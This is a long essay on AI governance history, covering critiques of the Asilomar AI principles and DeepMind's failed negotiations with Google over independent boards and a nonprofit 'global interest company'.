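Alexander thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch "a bunch of geniuses" debate them. He had a point, since nobody at DeepMind or anywhere else would have opposed the principle that AI should benefit as many people as possible. He also suspected that the conference had made it look as if everyone valued safety research, whether or not they did. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and sat on the morning panel with Hassabis, supplied some evidence for this in March 2018 when he told another conference that worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

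The principles also had no means of enforcement, and people they would govern did much of the writing. Google's Peter Norvig, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and IBM's Francesca Rossi were on the organising committee. Company researchers know where the dangers are, and a company is more likely to follow rules that its own researchers helped to write, but they also have an interest in rules that place no burden on their employers.

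The geneticists of 1975 also regulated themselves, and they went further. One reader of Slate Star Codex recalled that they banned cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and large experiments with potentially harmful products. The reader thought the bans had only delayed science, since laboratories now do all of this routinely, and was glad that the AI conference had restricted nothing. Another replied that the bans were sensible given how little anyone knew about genes at the time. The second view seems better, because the geneticists could loosen the rules once they knew more, and they did.

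Unlike AI researchers, the geneticists also got much of their funding from the US National Institutes of Health, which turned their concerns into guidelines. Alphabet funded DeepMind, so no outside funder could have made the Asilomar principles a condition of its work.

The organisers replied, in effect, that they had wanted to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision at all, not to write regulations. They published the principles as the start of a discussion, with interviews in which signatories explained or criticised them, including Weld's complaint. The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists further articles for readers to debate, including "Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?" The organisers' defence was reasonable for a first attempt, but in 2017 no one had the job of turning the discussion into rules, and Hassabis's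 idea of a joint period of verification was not among the 23 principles.

### The organisers' later demands

The Future of Life Institute calls the Asilomar principles one of the earliest and most influential sets of AI governance principles, and the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab credits them in its glossary with continuing to inform debate. Neither source gives an example of a laboratory that changed its plans because of them.

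The institute has since made demands that are harder for companies to accept. In 2023 it called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, and its 2025 statement on superintelligence went further. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares the signatories. Laboratory leaders backed the Asilomar principles, but support for the pause came from researchers such as Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Hassabis did sign a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Like the principles, it committed him to no particular action.

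Tegmark helped to organise the Asilomar conference, which relied on the goodwill of AI companies. In February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, he said that people's safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to act.

Hassabis has kept his view of the problem. AI News' *Davos 2026 recap* reports that he and Amodei, who had also spoken at Asilomar, appeared together at Davos in January 2026. Both said they would prefer more time to get safety and governance right, but that competition between countries made it hard for everyone to slow down together. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* reports that they supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, partly to gain time for safety. These limits are closer to Bostrom's proposal on the panel than to Hassabis's, because they lengthen one side's lead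 without requiring the leaders to wait.

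## The attempt to free DeepMind from Google's control

When Hassabis told the Asilomar audience that laboratories should agree on safety procedures, he was also privately trying to free DeepMind from Google's control. The talks had started in late 2015 and went on through 2017 without producing a contract. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Mallaby's biography, lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind go.

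Mallaby worked partly from internal documents leaked to him, and he told Mounk that the negotiation was called Project Mario. His biography is the main source for the order of events up to the end of 2017. Parmy Olson, who broke the story in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2021, gives the other detailed account and later wrote *Supremacy*, a book about Hassabis and Altman. The two accounts agree in outline. Olson is less precise with dates, at least when speaking. She told the podcast Keen On America that Google bought DeepMind in 2015, but the purchase was in 2014.

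### A board of nine

In 2015 Google reorganised as a group of companies under a new parent, Alphabet, which let ventures such as the self-driving car project Waymo become separate businesses. Olson says the founders heard that DeepMind could do the same. The SpaceX meeting that August had left them with a safety board whose outside members could only give advice, whereas a separate company could have a board of directors with votes.

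The founders proposed a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. A majority would take five votes, so if Google wanted to sell a DeepMind system that the laboratory's members thought unsafe, each side would need to win over two of the independents. If the founders were the ones rushing, the other six members could stop them. This board could also start work immediately, whereas the panel under the Review Agreement had to wait for AGI.

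This 3-3-3 board was the best protection for the public that anyone had yet suggested for DeepMind, but it depended on Alphabet's restraint. A majority of the shares is normally enough to remove a director of a British company, and Alphabet owned all of DeepMind's. A company can adopt rules that prevent this, but only if its owner accepts them. Alphabet also funded DeepMind. DeepMind charged other Alphabet companies £54m for its services in 2017, according to Hodson, but that covered only a small part of its costs. If Alphabet had lost a board vote, it could still have cut DeepMind's budget.

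In the summer of 2016 the talks produced a term sheet, a usually non-binding summary of the main points that lawyers later turn into a contract. That November Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in the reorganisation, resisted the plan.

Page had bought DeepMind and had what Olson calls a "very special bond" with Hassabis. He let the laboratory do more or less as it liked because he trusted Hassabis. Pichai had no such history with Hassabis, and he ran the business whose products stood to gain most from DeepMind's research.

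He also had reasonable grounds to object. Google had paid for the company and covered its losses, and AlphaGo's victory that March had made DeepMind much more valuable. Mallaby told Mounk that a for-profit company couldn't accept outsiders having a say over its proprietary technology. Two outsiders had already heard DeepMind's plans and then backed OpenAI, although outside directors would have owed DeepMind a duty of loyalty. But Google had accepted the principle of outside oversight when it bought the laboratory, and the founders were asking for a stronger version of what it had already promised them.

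### A billion dollars at Asilomar

The founders' fallback was to raise $5 billion from outside investors. Hassabis and Suleyman turned to Hoffman, who pledged $1 billion during the Asilomar conference in January 2017. He was an odd choice because he had helped fund OpenAI 13 months earlier and Hassabis had felt double-crossed. But he had also shown that he would pay to have AGI developed outside Google. After the pledge, Hassabis left the conference early to see Pichai.

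The pledge improved his bargaining position but could not free DeepMind by itself. As the only shareholder, Google owned the laboratory's code and patents and could refuse any sale. After AlphaGo, Google would surely have wanted far more than it had paid three years earlier. If it refused to sell, the founders could use the money only to leave and start again.

That threat was serious because Google owned DeepMind's work but could not stop its researchers from resigning. Hodson reports that many of them felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to the parent company, and that Google was better off keeping them at a distance than losing them to Facebook or Apple. But if they resigned, they would have left behind their programs and Google's computers, and the founders and early employees still had money to collect from the sale if they stayed long enough. In 2019 a source close to the company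 told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed the founders' payout by two years.

A walkout would also have been a bad result for anyone worried about AGI. Google would have kept the technology and lost the people who had asked for limits on it, and another laboratory would have joined the race to build AGI. The founders may never have meant to leave, but the threat could still help them bargain if Pichai thought they might.

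Five billion dollars was also less than it sounded. Techyes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* gives DeepMind's loss for 2019 as £477 million, or about $660 million. At that rate the money would have lasted between seven and eight years, assuming that costs stopped rising and Alphabet kept buying DeepMind's services, but costs kept rising. OpenAI has projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, a rate that would use up $5 billion in a little over four months.

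New investors would have wanted something in return too. If they expected a profit, DeepMind would have replaced one commercial owner with several, and the founders would have had to negotiate again over who could veto a dangerous project. Hoffman might have been an easier owner than Google, but someone who invests a billion dollars usually gets some influence.

### The global interest company

In June 2017 the founders told their staff about a more ambitious design, a "global interest company". Olson told Hendrix (2024), in *The Race for AI Supremacy*, that it was to be something like a charity or a United Nations body. She says the founders flew the whole staff to a retreat in Scotland to announce that DeepMind would become a separate organisation, and that the staff loved the idea. She doesn't date the trip, but this was probably the June 2017 announcement.

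The founders wanted to remove the shareholder who could overrule everyone else. *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (Slashdot, 2021) quotes a *Journal* report that one of their ideas was a legal structure meant for nonprofit groups, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful AI. A nonprofit has no owners who can sell it or take its profits, and its board has to serve a stated purpose. The founders hoped to fill their board with very senior public figures and approached Barack Obama, Al Gore, and people connected with the UN and universities. Olson says some of them agreed to join.

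Board members like these would have avoided one problem with the SpaceX meeting, because a former president was unlikely to start a rival laboratory. Google would also have found it hard to bully them or dismiss them quietly. But they would have lacked technical knowledge, and would have relied mostly on the founders and their researchers to tell them when a learning program was behaving strangely and why it mattered. The board could therefore have stopped Google from misusing a system more easily than it could have caught a mistake by DeepMind.

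Olson reports that Google signed a term sheet promising DeepMind $15 billion over ten years "as a kind of endowment". She gives no date, so this may be the term sheet of 2016 or a later one. A true endowment, paid up front, would have closed the gap in the 3-3-3 plan, because Alphabet could not have punished the board by withholding money it had already handed over. But this money was spread over ten years, and if Google could stop paying after a disagreement, it would have kept much of its power over the laboratory. The sum was generous for the time, averaging $1.5 billion a year, more than twice DeepMind's loss in 2019. OpenAI's projected loss for 2026 alone is nearly as large as the full $15 billion.

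Days after the June announcement, Google sent back a redraft that undid the plan. The founders had told their staff about a company that existed only in draft documents. They may have been overconfident, or they may have hoped that Google would find it harder to refuse once the whole laboratory was looking forward to independence. If so, it was a poor gamble, because Google still owned everything DeepMind needed to become independent, including its patents.

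In Olson's slightly different account, Google agreed to the spin-out and changed its mind years later, during the Covid pandemic. The two accounts are compatible if Google accepted the general idea more than once and its lawyers then objected to the details. Even if Google never intended to agree, it had a reason to keep talking, because the researchers had less reason to leave while they expected independence.

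### Safety, independence and money

The founders said they wanted independence from Google because one company should not control AGI. Olson was struck that both Hassabis and Altman worried about corporate control rather than "killer robots". If she is right, the negotiations were only partly about the risk community's main fear, losing control of AI, since moving an uncontrollable machine from Google to a nonprofit would not make it safer. A better board could still have helped by delaying a release until researchers had tested a system properly, or by refusing to cut corners when a rival got close. Mallaby says that in 2014 Hassabis wanted an oversight board with the final say over how Google rolled out AI, which would cover both corporate control and uncontrollable AI.

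As during the sale, the founders also had ordinary reasons to want independence. Under the proposals, DeepMind's leaders would have answered to a board on which they sat, instead of to an owner who could overrule them. Even three votes out of nine would have been a gain, because in 2016 they had no votes that Alphabet had to respect. Every design would have given both the outsiders and the founders more power at Google's expense, so we can't tell from the designs whose power the founders cared about more.

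Staff pay was a further reason. A separate company could give its researchers shares in their own laboratory, whose value would rise with its discoveries, while the value of Alphabet shares depends mostly on advertising. DeepMind had struggled with pay in the years before the sale, when, according to Olson, large companies were offering its engineers two or three times their salaries. Shares would be much harder to offer under a nonprofit structure, so by the time the founders settled on the global interest company, they had either found a way round the problem or given up some of the money, which would count in favour of their sincerity.

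There is some other evidence that the founders were sincere. According to Olson, they rejected an $800 million offer from Facebook, $150 million more than Google's, because Mark Zuckerberg would not accept an ethics board with legal control of AGI. Hassabis had other reasons to prefer Google, but the founders' interest in involving Barack Obama also suggests that they wanted more than freedom from head office.

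Suleyman had set up a review panel for DeepMind's health division, and one of its members, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017. People familiar with the matter told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was more "window-dressing" than oversight. They said he had asked Suleyman to give its members the powers of non-executive directors, and that Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this, and the panel's head, Julian Huppert, argued that its members' freedom to speak publicly was a more radical safeguard. If Hodson's sources are right, Suleyman was refusing to let outsiders vote on his own division at about the time he was pressing Google to let outsiders vote on DeepMind's future.

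Mallaby portrays Suleyman as the driving force behind the talks and Hassabis as impatient to get back to science. That fits their earlier behavior, since Suleyman had pressed for independent oversight during the sale and had given the talk on pitchforks. Other accounts give Hassabis a larger role. Olson refers to "the founders" throughout. Hodson, writing in 2019, saw independence as Hassabis's own cause and compared his dealings with Google to a long game he meant to win. Hassabis also helped recruit Hoffman and went to Pichai in person.

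Both men had reasons to support Mallaby's version of events by the time he interviewed them. Hassabis was running Google's AI research and had little to gain from being remembered for trying to take DeepMind away from Google. Suleyman had moved to Microsoft and could be proud of having fought for outside control. Mallaby's leaked documents should be more reliable than either man's memory, but they would be better evidence of who wrote the proposals than of who wanted them most. Hassabis may have wanted independence as much as Suleyman did and just disliked the meetings.

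### How the talks ended

At the end of 2017 DeepMind still belonged entirely to Alphabet, and another attempt at a deal in 2018 also failed. In November 2018 Google announced a health division, and five days later it emerged that DeepMind's health team would join it. The hospitals that worked with DeepMind had three days' notice. The transfer showed how easily Google could absorb part of the laboratory. It also raised questions about patient data, which Suleyman had written in 2016 would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind said that no contract would move without the hospitals' consent, and that Google could not use the data for other products simply because it ran the service.

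Staff did not learn until April 2021, when Hassabis told them on a video call, that the effort to win a more autonomous structure had ended. Most of them were "very, very disappointed", according to Olson. Google had rejected the nonprofit idea because it thought the idea made no sense after all the money it had spent on DeepMind. By then Page had stepped down and Suleyman had left DeepMind for a job at Google, so Hassabis had lost both his protector and his main ally in the talks.

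Hassabis also told the staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Olson identified it as the Advanced Technology Review Council, Google's highest review body. Unlike the guests at SpaceX, its members could stop a project. But the founders had asked in 2014 for a check on Google, and this was a committee of Google's own managers. In a cheerful public statement, a DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had "explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and had kept its "operational autonomy". The spokesperson did not mention the plan to raise $5 billion and leave.

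### "Safety isn't about governance structures"

Hassabis later concluded that "Safety isn't about governance structures," according to Mallaby's biography. He now puts more faith in being involved when Google makes its decisions.

He had reason to be disillusioned. The safety board's only meeting helped a competitor, and several years of legal work on better boards produced nothing. OpenAI started as a nonprofit but was moving away from that structure by the time Olson spoke to Hendrix in 2024. Olson thinks the cost of building AI pushes every laboratory towards a large technology company, and that the founders' ideals were unlikely to prevent this. A board also cannot make a machine safe, because researchers have to find out why a system misbehaves, which takes computers and time.

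Staying with Google eased the commercial pressure on DeepMind. Hassabis told Axios at Davos that DeepMind felt no "immediate pressure" to make "knee-jerk decisions" about raising money through advertising. OpenAI was already testing adverts at the time. An independent DeepMind would probably have had to raise billions from investors every year, and might have rushed out products to please them.

The talks are weak evidence that governance structures don't work, because Google never let DeepMind try one. The guests at SpaceX had no votes, the 3-3-3 board never met, and the global interest company existed only on paper, for a few days. The founders failed to persuade Google to give up control of a company it had already bought. They had far more bargaining power in 2013, when Google and Facebook both wanted DeepMind, and they might have got a proper board then if they had insisted on putting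 its members and powers in writing before they signed.

A place in the company's leadership also protects the public only while the right person holds it and the others listen. Hassabis had already seen how much depended on one person when Page stepped down. When Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026, Google did not name a successor. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View and that the lab was losing some independence. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson said Hassabis was taking on an expanded role in science and long-term strategy. He may well have more influence over Alphabet as its chief scientist, but nobody outside the company can check this, and Alphabet can change his role again.

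Later that month DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving about 90 people who work on responsible AI out of DeepMind and into the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models, including cybersecurity threats. They may be wrong, since a team closer to head office might find it easier to get the attention of Google's leaders. But under any of the designs from 2016 and 2017, they could have taken the question to directors who did not work for Google. So could the employees who objected to the Pentagon agreement in 2026, who could only write to Pichai.

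Hassabis does not seem to reject all governance structures. Mallaby told Mounk that Hassabis has long advocated an international body for AI, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, which would set policies for governments to enforce. Such a body would give outsiders more power over Google than the 3-3-3 board could. His objection may therefore be only to structures inside a company, where the owner can refuse or rewrite them, and the talks with Google support him on that point. Mallaby similarly concludes from the leaked documents that governments have to intervene because companies won't bind themselves. Until they do, having a say in decisions is a substitute for the outside control that Hassabis once asked Google to accept.
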